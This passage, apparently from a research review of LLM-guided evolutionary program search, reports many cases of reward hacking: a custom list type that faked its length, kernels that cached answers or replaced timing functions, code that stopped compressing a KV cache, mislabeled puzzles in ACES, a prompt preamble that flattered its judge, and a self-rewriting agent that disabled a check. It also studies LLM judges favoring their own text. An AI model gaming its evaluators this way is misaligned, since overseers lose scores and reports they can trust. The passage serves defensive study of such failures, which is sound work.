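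Human choices often mattered more than the search method. On one problem, every method improved the best known bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521, where lower is better. The researchers then rewrote the problem in an easier-to-search form, and every method reached 0.3482. On another problem, ShinkaEvolve found the best known result in all three runs when its prompt included expert hints, but in only one of three without them.

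In a larger comparison, *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 600 runs of OpenEvolve, EvoX and a third system, AdaEvolve, on five tasks, with 40 runs of 200 iterations for each combination of system and task. Studies usually give evolution and independent sampling the same number of programs. But the prompt for an evolved program contains its parent and part of the archive, so each one took 16,000 to 39,000 tokens, compared with 4,000 to 6,000 for a program written from scratch. With the same number of tokens, independent sampling gets about six times as many attempts.

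The researchers gave both sides the same number of tokens and removed programs that had fooled the evaluator. They repeated parts of the comparison with two other models. The table gives evolution's lead over independent sampling, with the range across the three systems:

| Task | GPT-5 mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heilbronn (spreading points in a triangle) | 23% to 28% | 17% to 26% | not tested |
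| Circle packing | 1% to 4% | 1% to 7% | not tested |
| Cost of sending data between clouds | −1% to 5% | not tested | 53% to 59% |
| Transaction scheduling | 2% to 4% | not tested | 15% to 25% |
| Running language models on servers | 0% | not tested | 6% to 15% |

With GPT-5 mini, evolution led by 5% or less in 12 of the 15 combinations of task and system. Oved and colleagues conclude that its advantage is often an accounting artifact. That is fair for the servers task, where no advantage remained, but less fair for circle packing, where a lead of 4% is very large. In Gideoni and colleagues' tests, the best packings from AlphaEvolve and ShinkaEvolve differed by about 0.005%, and sampling from scratch came within 0.2% of them.

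The comparison also stopped while evolution was still improving and sampling had almost leveled off. With more tokens, evolution's lead would probably have grown.

### Evidence that archives and lineages help

The Heilbronn results are the strongest evidence that inheritance helps. The task is to place points in a triangle so that the smallest triangle formed by any three of them is as large as possible. Evolution won with all three systems and both models tested, at equal cost and with 40 runs each. Oved and colleagues think this is because a good arrangement can be improved many times, whereas on the other tasks a fresh attempt is almost as good.

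Gideoni and colleagues' nine problems also included a Heilbronn problem. Sampling from scratch reached 0.0334 and ShinkaEvolve reached 0.0356, but the baseline that showed the model a random selection of earlier programs reached 0.0365, the same as AlphaEvolve. This result comes from a single problem, but it suggests that even here the benefit may come more from building on earlier programs than from selecting the best ones.

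Lange and colleagues provide the most direct evidence for selecting parents carefully. On circle packing, they compared ShinkaEvolve's usual rule, which spreads offspring across the archive, with two simpler ones. Always editing the original program, without feedback, gave the worst results. Always editing the current best program gave quick gains at first, but progress soon stalled. With the usual rule, results kept improving. Rejecting near-copies also helped a lot.

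In these tests, the version that always edited the original program lost both inheritance and feedback, so it isn't clear which loss mattered more. Lange and colleagues were also testing their own system. According to Oved and colleagues' summary, Beck and colleagues (2026) argue the opposite, that one can drop the archive and just sample many edits to the best verified solution. That would still be inheritance, but with a population of one, as in Arthur's combination lock.

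Long runs are not always better than many short ones. In *Evolution or Illusion?* (2026), Oved and colleagues looked at whether a fixed number of programs is better spent on longer runs or on more of them. With a tenth of the full budget on the servers task, EvoX did best with four runs of 196 iterations and OpenEvolve with 36 runs of 22. If lineages steadily accumulated improvements, one would expect long runs to do better more consistently.

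Rankings also changed with the number of runs. On the task of sending data between clouds, EvoX came last of the three systems when each had one run and first when each had 40. A comparison based on a single run, like the one with ShinkaEvolve above, could easily give the wrong ranking.

### Cumulative selection or repeated sampling

*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), a paper on using AlphaEvolve, describes a loop that "mimics natural selection". The phrase accurately describes the design, which meets Lewontin's conditions.

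How much the design accomplishes depends on the task and the model. If the model can write a nearly optimal program in one attempt, the loop is mostly an inefficient way of sampling many times, which seems to be the case for the servers task with GPT-5 mini. On Heilbronn, the loop is cumulative in Arthur's sense, because later programs build on earlier ones and reach scores that fresh attempts rarely reach. Even then, the family trees suggest a handful of large steps, each found among many failed attempts, rather than a long series of small improvements like the one that produced the eye.

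Stronger models could shift the balance either way. They write better first drafts, which favors sampling, but they may also make better edits. *What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?* (2026) found that a model's basic ability is distinct from its skill at improving programs in such a loop. All the comparisons above used smaller or older models than Gemini 4 Argon, which has been AlphaEvolve's default since October 26, 2026.

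## Evolved programs that exploit their tests

Oved and colleagues had to remove programs that had exploited the evaluator before they could compare evolution with independent sampling. Evolved programs have more ways than evolved prompts to score well without doing the task. A prompt can affect its score only through the answers a model gives, while a program runs on the evaluator's computer, often alongside the code that counts, times and checks its results.

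### A list with a false length

In *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, Bäuerle, Connors and colleagues (2026) followed 11 mathematicians who ran more than 2,300 AlphaEvolve experiments over three months. Each experiment had its own evaluator, which AlphaEvolve could not edit. One user reported that the system had invented its own kind of list and "updated the meaning of length."

The study doesn't describe the task or the repair, but such a trick could work as follows. Many problems in combinatorics ask for the largest set of objects that obeys some rule, so the evaluator has to count the objects. AlphaEvolve was evolving Python code, and the standard way to count a list's items in Python runs code that belongs to the list. A program can define its own kind of list, in which this code returns 1,000 when the list holds ten items. The evaluator would then score a set of ten as a set of 1,000. Locking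 the evaluator doesn't help, because it runs code that the program supplied. An evaluator that accepts only Python's ordinary lists would close this loophole.

The evolved programs could be more than 1,000 lines long, so users rarely judged them by reading the code. Instead, they looked at the score chart, the mathematical objects the programs had built, and pictures of those objects. One user said that often, when they "thought it was doing well, it was cheating."

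### Compression that discarded nothing

In *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution*, Poudel, Wu and colleagues (2026) used OpenEvolve to search for a rule that reduces a language model's memory use. When a model processes a prompt, it stores intermediate results for every token in a KV cache, which can take up as much memory as the model itself if the prompt is long. The rule chooses which tokens to keep in the cache. In the final test it had to discard 88% of them, and its score was the model's accuracy on RULER, a set of tasks with long prompts.

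Two of the four runs in one series produced rules that scored 95.6, close to the 95.7 the model scored with its full cache. This made the researchers suspicious, so they checked which tokens the rules had kept and found that both rules had kept every token.

The original code rearranged the tokens so that the best *k* came last, then took the last *k*. The language model had deleted the second step, which is five characters long, so the code returned every token. The evaluator measured accuracy but not compression, which made returning every token the best strategy.

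Poudel and colleagues restored the missing step and tested both rules again. One scored 68.2 and the other 27.0, while ChunkKV, a rule designed by people, scored 69.2. The researchers also changed the evaluator to treat the wrong number of tokens as invalid output, however accurate the model is.

The second failure happened in a longer run of 1,500 iterations. The code that picks the tokens was outside the section that OpenEvolve was supposed to edit, and comments marked the boundary. At iteration 1,073, the best rule scored 90.7 while actually discarding 83% of the tokens, within about half a point of the best rule in the study. At iteration 1,264, a program from another lineage scored 95.6. The language model had deleted the same step from the code outside the boundary.

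Only comments marked the boundary. OpenEvolve applied edits anywhere in the file, and its standard prompt didn't mention the markers. Poudel and colleagues propose rejecting edits outside the boundary, explaining the rule in the prompt, and having the evaluator detect rules that keep everything. The last change alone would have prevented both failures, while protecting the locked code would have prevented only the second.

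The deletion may have been a simple mistake, since it is an easy one to make and the model making the edits was fairly small. In an ordinary software project, someone would probably notice that the compression had stopped working and fix it, but here the deletion raised the score, so the loop kept it.

### Sakana's AI CUDA Engineer

In February 2025, Sakana AI announced a system that evolves kernels, the small programs that do calculations on graphics chips. Each kernel was meant to compute the same results as PyTorch, a standard library, in less time. The evaluator compared each kernel's output with PyTorch's and timed both. Lange, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *The AI CUDA Engineer*, reported speedups of up to 381 times and released an archive of about 30,000 kernels, which they described as verified.

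According to the newsletter Import AI (2025), a Twitter user examined some of the kernels and noticed that they avoided the correctness check. Sakana then issued a correction, quoted in Halfacree (2025), *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*, which said the system had found "a memory exploit in the evaluation code" and other loopholes in the benchmark's tasks. The company apologized and made its evaluator stricter. Before the announcement, Sakana had thrown out some other results because the system had reused output from an earlier PyTorch run.

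Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* describes a similar exploit in which the kernel does nothing. It passes because the evaluator reads the kernel's output from reused memory, which can still hold a correct answer.

In a follow-up paper, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025) ran their evolutionary system on 200 tasks from KernelBench, the most widely used test of this kind. The average speedup was 3.13 times, but it fell to 1.49 times when they removed 88 flawed tasks.

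The paper's two examples of "cheating" kernels both return correct answers. The first multiplies a matrix by a diagonal matrix, which has zeros everywhere except along its diagonal, and runs 51 times as fast as PyTorch. The PyTorch code does this inefficiently, while the evolved kernel multiplies each row by a single number, as a good programmer would.

The second kernel was 124 times as fast. Its task includes a step called softmax, which turns a list of numbers into shares that add up to 1. Each list in this task contained only one number, so its share was always 1, whatever the earlier calculations produced. The kernel used 1 directly. Its code still includes the earlier calculations, but nothing uses their result.

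The first kernel is arguably a fair improvement on slow code, and the second is a correct answer to a badly designed task. The researchers removed most of the 88 tasks at least partly because a language model had judged the PyTorch version inefficient. The drop from 3.13 to 1.49 therefore overstates how often kernels fooled the evaluator. It still shows how misleading the original average was, since a large speedup over inefficient code is of little use to anyone who already has a faster version.

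The new benchmark, robust-kbench, tests each kernel with several kinds of input and times it in more than one way. It also revealed ordinary overfitting on two simple tasks, where kernels tuned for one input size did worse on others. On a more complex task, the tuned kernels kept their advantage across sizes.

The original archive still needs screening before use. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) used the archive's fastest kernel for each problem as a comparison, but rejected any that gamed the test or merely called PyTorch and tried the next one. Sakana had suggested using the archive to train other models. Without similar screening, those models could learn exploits that evolved in a separate loop.

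### How one inflated score takes over

In best-of-*n* sampling, an exploit produces one bad answer. If a user samples 1,000 programs and finds that the top-scoring one exploits its test, they can discard it and take the runner-up. In a selection loop, the top-scoring program becomes a parent, so the runner-up may well be its offspring with the same exploit.

Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada (2026), in *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents*, studied this risk with a system called Vesper. They asked it to pack 26 circles into a unit square so that the sum of the radii was as large as possible. The best valid answers score around 2.636. When they turned off Vesper's check for exploits, one model produced programs that scored more than 10 billion.

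Vesper keeps up to five programs on each of five islands and chooses parents by rank. It picks a parent from the top fifth of the island 70% of the time, and on a full island the top fifth is a single program. The exploit, with its score of 10 billion, would therefore be the parent 70% of the time, and it would be chosen just as often if it had scored only 2.7. If Vesper drew parents in proportion to their scores, like the loop in the four-prompt example, the exploit would be the parent almost every time.

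Every 50 programs, Vesper also copies the best programs to neighboring islands, which form a ring. An exploit could reach all five islands within about 200 programs, and some runs produced more than 700.

ShinkaEvolve's rule, which makes a program less likely to be a parent the more offspring it has, would slow this down but not stop it, because the offspring inherit the exploit and start with no offspring of their own.

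An exploit is more dangerous than a lucky score because it keeps working when offspring inherit it. It also sets a score that programs that don't exploit the test may be unable to match. In the KV-cache run, a rule that discarded 83% of the tokens had little chance of beating one that discarded none. The search did not keep the good rule from iteration 1,073, so Poudel and colleagues had to go back to that iteration to report it.

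### How often programs exploit their tests

The largest measurement comes from *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, a 2026 study of thousands of attempts by three models to improve code. The agents could see their scores on a public set of tests, and the researchers also scored the code on hidden tests. The public score improved without any real gain in 73.8% of cases on KernelBench and 46.8% on ALE-Bench, which tests algorithm design.

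These figures include any improvement that failed to carry over to the hidden tests. Some of those improvements came from overfitting rather than from exploiting a flaw in the evaluator, as in the EvoTrace runs where the public score rose and the private score fell.

The rate also rose from 26.4% after 10 steps of optimization to 57.8% after 100. More attempts alone could explain this rise, without any cumulative selection. If every step had the same independent chance of producing the first exploit, a rate of 26.4% after 10 steps would imply about 95% after 100, far more than the observed 57.8%.

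The study combines results from five kinds of agent, so its headline hacking rates describe repeated optimization in general. They don't show whether evolving a population of competing programs leads to more hacking than having an agent keep revising one program. To find out, researchers would need to give both methods the same model, tests and number of attempts.

Lin, Modi and colleagues (2026), in *SOL-ExecBench*, found a lower rate with a narrower definition. Their agents at NVIDIA wrote kernels for 235 problems over several rounds and could build on valid solutions from earlier rounds. The researchers' checks flagged 14.5% of submissions as reward hacking.

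Some of these kernels calculated the answer during the correctness check and returned a stored copy when the evaluator timed them. Others moved work to where the timer didn't record it. Some returned an object that did its calculations only when the evaluator compared it with the correct answer. As with the list that had a false length, the evaluator ran code that came with the answer.

A few programs replaced the timing function. This is closer to self-favoring behavior than the other exploits, because it interferes with the process that decides which programs survive. An agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system that rewrites its own code, similarly disabled a check on its behavior. But NVIDIA ran every kernel in a separate process, so a kernel could not change other kernels' scores. These cases are still best described as reward hacking.

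### The same problem in reinforcement learning

Exploits like these don't require a population of programs. *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, by the AI company Poolside, describes a reinforcement-learning run for its Laguna M.1 model. Over one weekend, the model's score on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of software work, jumped by 20% to about 64%, which would have put it first on the leaderboard, ahead of much larger models. Its scores on other benchmarks didn't jump, so the company suspected a reward hack. It soon found and fixed the main exploit.

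In both evolutionary search and reinforcement learning, a model tries many solutions and a score determines which ones influence later attempts. In reinforcement learning, the exploit becomes part of the model's weights, so the model might use it on other tasks. An evolved exploit is in a program that people can read, and it enters a model's weights only if someone later trains a model on that program. Neither Poolside's account nor the studies above show which method produces exploits more often.

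### Stricter evaluators

Google Cloud's *Reward hacking prevention*, a page of advice for AlphaEvolve customers, lists several precautions. One is to confirm that the code outside the editable section hasn't changed, which would have stopped the second KV-cache failure. Another is to be suspicious of programs that finish in microseconds, because they have probably stored the answer. That should work for many math problems but not for kernels, since legitimate kernels can be just as fast.

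Other precautions would miss the false length. Google suggests banning certain Python commands, but a program can define a new kind of list without them. It also suggests running each program twice to see if the output changes, but a false length would be the same both times.

The page also recommends fixed random seeds, which make an evaluation give the same result every time. This stops programs from benefiting from a lucky draw, but it also makes the test predictable. Google's advice to test the winners on new data partly makes up for that predictability, but by then an exploit may have dominated the whole run. NVIDIA and robust-kbench instead vary the inputs, so that programs can't rely on one set of answers.

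Google recommends a larger penalty when programs violate a constraint because the penalty is too small. If that fails, it recommends telling the model that such solutions are invalid. This instruction, like the warning against cheating in KISS Sorcar, doesn't change the scores. Poudel and colleagues' approach is safer because their evaluator rejects any rule that keeps the wrong number of tokens, however accurate it is.

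NVIDIA's evaluator accepts only standard PyTorch objects, checks that the timing functions are unchanged, and has a language model inspect the code. People still review every kernel that might become a new baseline, because agents occasionally find new exploits. The 14.5% rate therefore counts only the exploits these checks caught.

Lin and colleagues also calculate the shortest time in which the hardware could do each task, and a kernel that beats this limit triggers an audit. Circle packing allows a similar test. The circles can't cover more than the area of the square, so the sum of π*r*² is at most 1. For 26 circles, the sum of the radii is then at most √(26/π), or about 2.88. An evaluator could automatically reject any higher sum.

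Such limits catch only blatant exploits. If the evaluator allowed circles to overlap slightly, a program could score 2.64, which would look like a new record and still be far below the limit. The KV-cache exploits were easy to spot because they scored almost the same as no compression, but a rule that kept only a few more tokens than it should would have been much harder to notice.

AlphaEvolve also has a critique agent, which looks for known loopholes before an experiment starts. Bäuerle and colleagues say that it was effective at finding common ones, but that reward hacks still often emerged during the runs.

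### Held-out tests

A held-out test in the KV-cache study didn't reveal the exploit because the software still didn't count the tokens. The loop had scored programs on a small part of RULER, and the two faulty rules then scored 95.6 on the full benchmark. The researchers found the exploit only by inspecting what the rules had kept.

*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) reports that reward hacking declined along a selected lineage of agents, so more selection doesn't always lead to more hacking. The researchers measured the decline on kernel tasks, which had played no part in selection. Their system selects agents by a numeric grade, while the agents themselves optimize a different signal. However, the results don't show which changes caused the decline. To show that separating the two signals was responsible, the researchers would need a comparison run that used one signal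 for both.

### Excluding suspect parents

In Vesper, after the evaluator scores a program, a second agent reads the code and decides whether it really solves the problem. Programs that fail this check can't become parents. Ishibashi and colleagues ran each version twice with the same number of tokens. For the runs without the check, they ignored any score above 3 when they picked the best result.

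| Model writing the programs | Could agents look up earlier attempts? | Programs flagged | Best valid score with check | Best valid score without check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | No | 7.8% | 2.63599 | 2.63599 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | Yes | 16.6% | 2.63110 | 2.63599 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-mini | No | 0% | 2.62721 | 2.63586 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-mini | Yes | 0% | 2.61232 | 2.63598 |

The paper says that the check improved the stronger model's results, but the best valid score was never higher with the check than without it. The check uses tokens that could have been used to generate more programs. With only two runs per version, though, luck may explain much of the difference.

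The unchecked runs did surprisingly well given how easily an exploit can take over, possibly because good solutions appeared before the exploits spread. Vesper with the stronger model matched the best human packing after using about a tenth of its budget. An early exploit could do more damage on a problem that needs longer lineages, such as Heilbronn.

Ishibashi and colleagues conclude that more capable models hack more. Their evidence is consistent with this, but it comes from two models and one task. The weaker model did all the checking, so it may have missed subtle exploits. It probably didn't miss blatant ones in its own programs, because none of those programs scored above the valid range even when the check was off.

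### Self-critique

*Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* tested a defense that needs fewer resources, in which the agent reviews its own work either at random or after a large jump in the public score. On KernelBench, this reduced hacking by 17 to 19 percentage points in some cases. On ALE-Bench, it had no consistent benefit, and hacking increased in some settings.

Reviewing the code after a large jump is sensible, since the exploits in the KV-cache study and at Poolside both appeared as such jumps. But an agent that misunderstood the task when it wrote the code may misunderstand it again during the review.

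## Evolution scored by a language model

Most of the evolved programs that exploited their tests got around a piece of code, such as a timer or a token count. When the evaluator is a language model, wording alone can be enough to exploit it. The false assurance in the physics prompt worked this way, and Word Chain's language-model grader similarly rewarded confident claims. A persuasive phrase that raises the score and tends to survive rewriting is a heritable advantage, even if it has nothing to do with the task.

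Developers use language models as judges because no ordinary program can measure how good a poem is. *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback* (2023) describes an evolutionary loop for creative writing in which language models write the new texts, score their quality and sort them by type. Human raters agreed reasonably well with the scores. But scores can match human ratings on most texts and still be far too high for a few, and a loop that keeps the highest-scoring texts will tend to collect those few.

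### MAP-Elites

ACES and Rainbow Teaming, two systems whose searches produced outputs that their evaluators misjudged, build on an archive method called MAP-Elites. Mouret and Clune (2015) use robots to explain it in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*. The user chooses a score, such as speed, and a few features, such as height and weight. Dividing each feature into ranges produces a grid of cells, one for each combination of ranges.

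The loop fills some cells with random designs. It then picks an occupied cell at random, makes a changed copy of the design there, and measures the copy's speed, height and weight. If the cell for that height and weight is empty, the copy goes there. If the cell is occupied, the copy replaces the current design only if it is faster. The archive is the population, and at the end it holds the fastest robot found for each combination of height and weight.

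A slow robot can have as many offspring as a fast one, as long as no faster robot is in the same category. This preserves variety, but it also means that a candidate can survive because its category is unusual, even if its score is low. A robot's weight is hard to fake, but if a language model assigns the categories, a sentence may be enough to put a candidate in the wrong one.

### ACES and the false labels

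Pourcel, Colas and colleagues (2023), in *Generating a Diversity of Challenging Programming Puzzles with Autotelic Generative Models*, built ACES to produce varied and hard Python puzzles. A model tries each puzzle 50 times to measure its difficulty. Puzzles score higher when fewer attempts succeed, but ACES discards any puzzle the model never solves. A labeling model then picks the skills each puzzle requires from a list of 20, and each combination of skills is a cell.

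In each round, ACES chooses a target combination at random and takes one puzzle from each of the three nearest occupied cells. A language model uses these as examples to write new puzzles for the target, so the examples are in effect the parents.

In early tests, the writing model produced simple, generic puzzles and listed the target skills in the description, although the code didn't need them. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of anecdotes about unexpected AI behavior, describes a run that began with only three puzzles. The writing model put its claims in a comment above the code, and the labeling model repeated them. Most of the archive's cells filled up, so it seemed to hold a great variety of puzzles.

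Pourcel and colleagues report that the mislabeled puzzles were used as examples unusually often because they were labeled with rare combinations of skills, and that this passed the misleading descriptions on to later generations. The rule for choosing examples helps explain why. Most of the roughly 21,700 cells are empty, so a puzzle with no close neighbors is among the three nearest for many targets. In the published version of ACES, a puzzle alone in its cell is also chosen every time, while an easy puzzle that shares its cell with one harder puzzle is chosen about once in 150 draws. A false label could therefore keep an easy puzzle from being compared with hard ones.

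The exploit probably began as mutation bias, because the writing model had the target skills in its instructions and repeated them. Selection then favored the puzzles that carried claims about these skills, though without a neutral control it's hard to say how much of the spread was due to selection.

To fix this, ACES now has a model describe each finished puzzle without seeing the target skills, and the labeling model works from that description and the code. The difficulty score was harder to fake because it came from real attempts at solving the puzzle. Pourcel and colleagues thought of one way to fake it, a puzzle that accepts any answer one time in 50, but they never saw one. Such a puzzle would pass the solvability test about 64% of the time and usually score close to the maximum for difficulty.

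### Rainbow Teaming

Rainbow Teaming searches for prompts that make a language model respond unsafely, so that developers can find its weaknesses. The first version scored each prompt by a second model's estimate of the probability that the response was unsafe. Mikayel Samvelyan, who worked on the project, told Dharna and colleagues that the search found prompts that fooled the scoring model as well as the target. The scoring model began to classify safe responses as unsafe, and the archive filled with prompts that didn't work.

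The researchers replaced the score with a judge that compares two responses. Samvelyan says this judge was more resistant but gives no figures. One plausible reason is that an odd response can get an extreme score on its own but looks less convincing beside one that is actually unsafe.

The order of the answers can also bias a comparison. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had judges from four families of open-weight models compare pairs of answers in both orders. Swapping the order changed the winner in 55.4% of cases, and the judges picked the first answer 78% of the time. With judges like these, a loop that always listed the archive's current occupant first would rarely replace it. Showing each pair in both orders and declaring a tie when the verdicts differ removes this advantage, but with these judges more than half of all comparisons would be ties.

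### A prompt that adopted its judge's vocabulary

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes in detail the production prompt that came to include the terms its judge preferred. The loop was improving an agent that reviews contracts. In this kind of task, the agent decides whether a clause breaks the rules, quotes the offending text and explains the decision. A language model then judges whether the explanation matches a human reviewer's.

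One mutation made the agent begin every explanation with a fixed preamble full of the judge's preferred terms. The pass rate for explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, while the agent's precision in finding defects did not change.

Wahi's test sets for this kind of task have at most 19 cases, and in a set that small, 23.1% can only be 3 out of 13. As with merging recipes, luck on a small set can inflate the winning score without any exploit. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) studied loops that keep a change if it scores better. The final score overstated true accuracy by 13 to 20 points when the loop reused the same 16 questions, and the error fell to 1 to 5 points with 256 questions. A rise of 57 points is much larger than these errors, and the text of the mutation makes the cause fairly clear.

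Some of the new passes may have been deserved. Wahi also describes a judge that failed a correct explanation because a standard phrase was missing, so the preamble may sometimes have only helped the judge recognize explanations that were already correct. Even then, the higher score did not mean that the agent had become better at finding problems in contracts.

Better instructions for the judge may not help much. Wahi rewrote the instructions of another judge, which rated code, over four rounds without improving its agreement with reference ratings. Requiring that judge to write its reasons before its score raised exact agreement from 42.6% to 51.9%, but this was only five more matches out of 54, and another model had produced most of the reference ratings.

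Wahi's current system has a language model review each proposed edit to a prompt, but mechanical checks and a new test run can overrule it. They rejected or reversed 13 changes, including six that the reviewer had approved but that lowered the pass rate, in one case from 88.9% to 33.3%. The preamble would have passed the new test run because it raised the pass rate.

### Why distance does not rank the methods

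In *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, Wahi compares three ways to raise a flawed score: changing a model's weights, selecting among its outputs (best-of-*n*) and rewriting its prompt. One might expect the method that can move a model furthest from its original behavior to be the most vulnerable. Training can make a very rare behavior common, while best-of-*n* can only return answers that the original model produced. Prompt rewriting is harder to rank because small edits can have large effects.

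Wahi measures distance with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if the model produces every output as often as before and grows as the probabilities shift. The quantity of interest is the gap between the average score and the average true quality. If the judge's errors all lie within a range of width *M*, a change of distance *d* can alter the gap by at most

*M* · √(*d*/2)

For best-of-*n*, *d* is at most ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*. With two samples, the gap can therefore grow by at most 0.31*M*. With 20 samples, the formula gives a limit slightly above *M*, which adds no information because the gap can never change by more than *M*.

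Even when the limit is informative, it only gives the worst case. Suppose a model produces three outputs equally often. All of them are worthless, but the judge gives the second one full marks:

| | Output 1 | Output 2 (overrated) | Output 3 | Distance | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 0 | 0.33 |
| After method A | 70% | 15% | 15% | 0.280 | 0.15 |
| After method B | 33.3% | 40% | 26.7% | 0.013 | 0.40 |

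Method A moves the model about twenty times as far as method B, but moves it away from the judge's mistake. Method B barely moves the model and makes the gap worse.

Wahi proves one ranking of methods. If one method can reach every behavior that another can, its worst case is at least as bad. But the first method may never find that worst case, and a weaker method with better feedback may find a serious exploit sooner.

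A second example has five possible outputs and an average true quality of 0.31 at the start. When the judge overrated two rare outputs, best-of-*n* first raised true quality to 0.68, then lowered it toward 0.10 as the number of samples grew. A more restricted method, standing in for prompts, ended at 0.60. When the judge instead overrated the most common output, the restricted method fell to 0.04. These calculations use invented numbers, so they can't show how real models behave, but they do show that a developer needs to know whether the judge overrates outputs the model rarely writes or ones it often writes. Some of the overrated outputs may be ones the model often writes, because many language-model judges seem to overrate text like their own.

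### Measuring self-preference

A judge model may often pick its own answers because they are better, so recent studies control for quality. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) subtracts an independent rating from the score a judge gives its own answer, while *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) compares answers of equal quality.

In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) compared how language models ranked their own answers with how other models ranked the same answers. Eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen answered 620 questions from practicing doctors, and each model then ranked all eight answers to every question without seeing who wrote them. On average, a judge ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other seven judges did. All eight judges favored themselves, by between 0.32 places for Qwen 3.8 27B and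 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Ranking the judges by these numbers would be a mistake. The other judges placed Claude Opus 5's answers about second on average, so its own verdict could raise them by only about one place, which it did. The doctors' review is also unfinished, and a judge that disagrees with the other seven about its own answer might occasionally be right.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, used a different control. A model that gets a question wrong may also be bad at telling which of two answers is right, and may pick its own by guessing. They replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question and checked how often the judge chose it. Across 37,448 comparisons, such errors accounted for about 90% of the apparent self-preference.

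The other results were mixed. Qwen2.5-72B favored its own wrong answers on MMLU over other models' wrong answers by 19 percentage points. When judging news summaries, GPT-4 chose its own inferior summaries 18 percentage points less often than other models' inferior summaries. Most of these models are much older than the ones Ansari and colleagues tested, so the two studies don't necessarily conflict.

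Awuni and colleagues measured how much judges favor answers from their own family, meaning models from the same developer and series. When they compared how different judges treated the same family's answers, Qwen and Yi each favored their own family by 7.6 points. The average over the four families was 6.7 points, and controlling for human ratings did not reduce the effect. A simpler comparison made Qwen look strongly biased and Yi almost neutral, but only because Qwen wrote the best answers and Yi the worst.

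### Familiar text and claims of authorship

Familiarity is the most likely explanation for the judges' preference for answers from their own model family. For the judges in Awuni and colleagues' study, each token of a same-family answer was about twice as probable as a token of another family's answer. Adjusting for this difference reduced the measured preference by 61%. This doesn't prove that predictability causes the preference, since other features of a family's style could correlate with it.

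Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, removed style by having ten models each choose 20 story elements from a list of 200 ready-made sentences. The models then judged one another's choices. A simple classifier could identify the model from its choices about half the time, compared with 10% by chance. Yet the judges showed no overall preference for their own choices after the researchers controlled for quality and excluded two judges that gave at least 81% of their ratings on two neighboring scores.

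The researchers then labeled each set either "your own selection" or "another language model", sometimes falsely. Sets labeled "your own selection" scored 0.29 to 0.57 points higher on a seven-point scale, regardless of who had made the selection. So a claim of authorship can influence a judge even when there is no familiar style to recognize.

Ansari and colleagues seem to have found the opposite. Showing the names of the models slightly reduced self-preference, from 1.24 places to 1.15. The wording may explain the difference, since a model may not link its product name to itself, whereas "your own" refers to it explicitly.

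Hiding names therefore does little to reduce the familiarity bias. Ansari and colleagues' judges favored themselves by 1.26 places without a rubric, about as much as with one. *Evolution without an Oracle* (2025), which evolves solutions with a language-model judge, breaks each task into specific requirements to make the judgments more consistent. That may well make selection less erratic, but Ansari and colleagues' result suggests that it won't remove self-preference.

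Using judges from several model families could partly cancel out their individual preferences, but not the biases they share. In the medical study, an answer twice as long ranked 1.31 places higher on average, a slightly larger effect than self-preference. Longer answers may be more complete, but a prompt that produces them can also very easily pass that trait on to its offspring.

### Self-preference over many generations

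A small bias could matter more in a loop than in a single comparison. Suppose half of a large population comes from the judge's family and half from other families, all equally good. Each round, the loop pairs members at random and replaces each pair's loser with a copy of the winner. If the judge's family wins 55% of mixed pairs, which is roughly what Awuni and colleagues' figures imply, its share grows from 50% to about 73% after ten rounds and 89% after twenty.

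This calculation assumes that offspring keep their parent's style. In many loops they wouldn't, because one model rewrites everything and gives every lineage the same style. If that model is also the judge, all the candidates are its own text, and much of the advantage cancels out. Selection could still favor the versions most predictable to the judge.

There is little direct evidence about repeated rounds of selection. *Pride and Prejudice* (2024) reports the closest experiment, in which models criticized and revised their own text up to ten times. Their ratings of their own work rose faster than its measured quality, so their bias toward it grew. But each model revised a single text and didn't choose among competing lineages, so the experiment shows how self-assessment can drift without testing the effects of selection. Researchers could test those effects by running the same evolutionary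 loop with judges from different model families, adding a neutral control, and having people grade every generation.

### Biased judges and self-favoring candidates

When a judge outside the population gives familiar text higher scores, the candidates that benefit merely happen to be written in a style it overrates. A candidate that falsely claimed to be the judge's own work would be actively favoring itself, and Chae and colleagues' results suggest the claim might raise its score. This would still be reward hacking, as with ACES's comments.

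A judge that belongs to the population can affect its own survival. Suppose eight models rank one another's answers and the developer copies the winners. A judge that ranks its own answers too high makes itself more likely to be copied, at the others' expense. That would be self-favoring behavior even if the only cause were a preference for predictable text. The eight models in the medical study did rank one another, but nobody copied or discarded them based on the results.

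## Coding agents that rewrite themselves

A mutation operator, like a judge, can belong to the population, and then it shapes the offspring. Promptbreeder did this on a small scale by evolving its own instructions for rewriting prompts. The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM), from 2025, went much further, with a population of coding agents that each produce offspring by editing their own code.

The name comes from Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only when it can prove that the change will help. Such proofs are practically impossible for real agents, so the DGM tests each change instead.

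### How the Darwin Gödel Machine works

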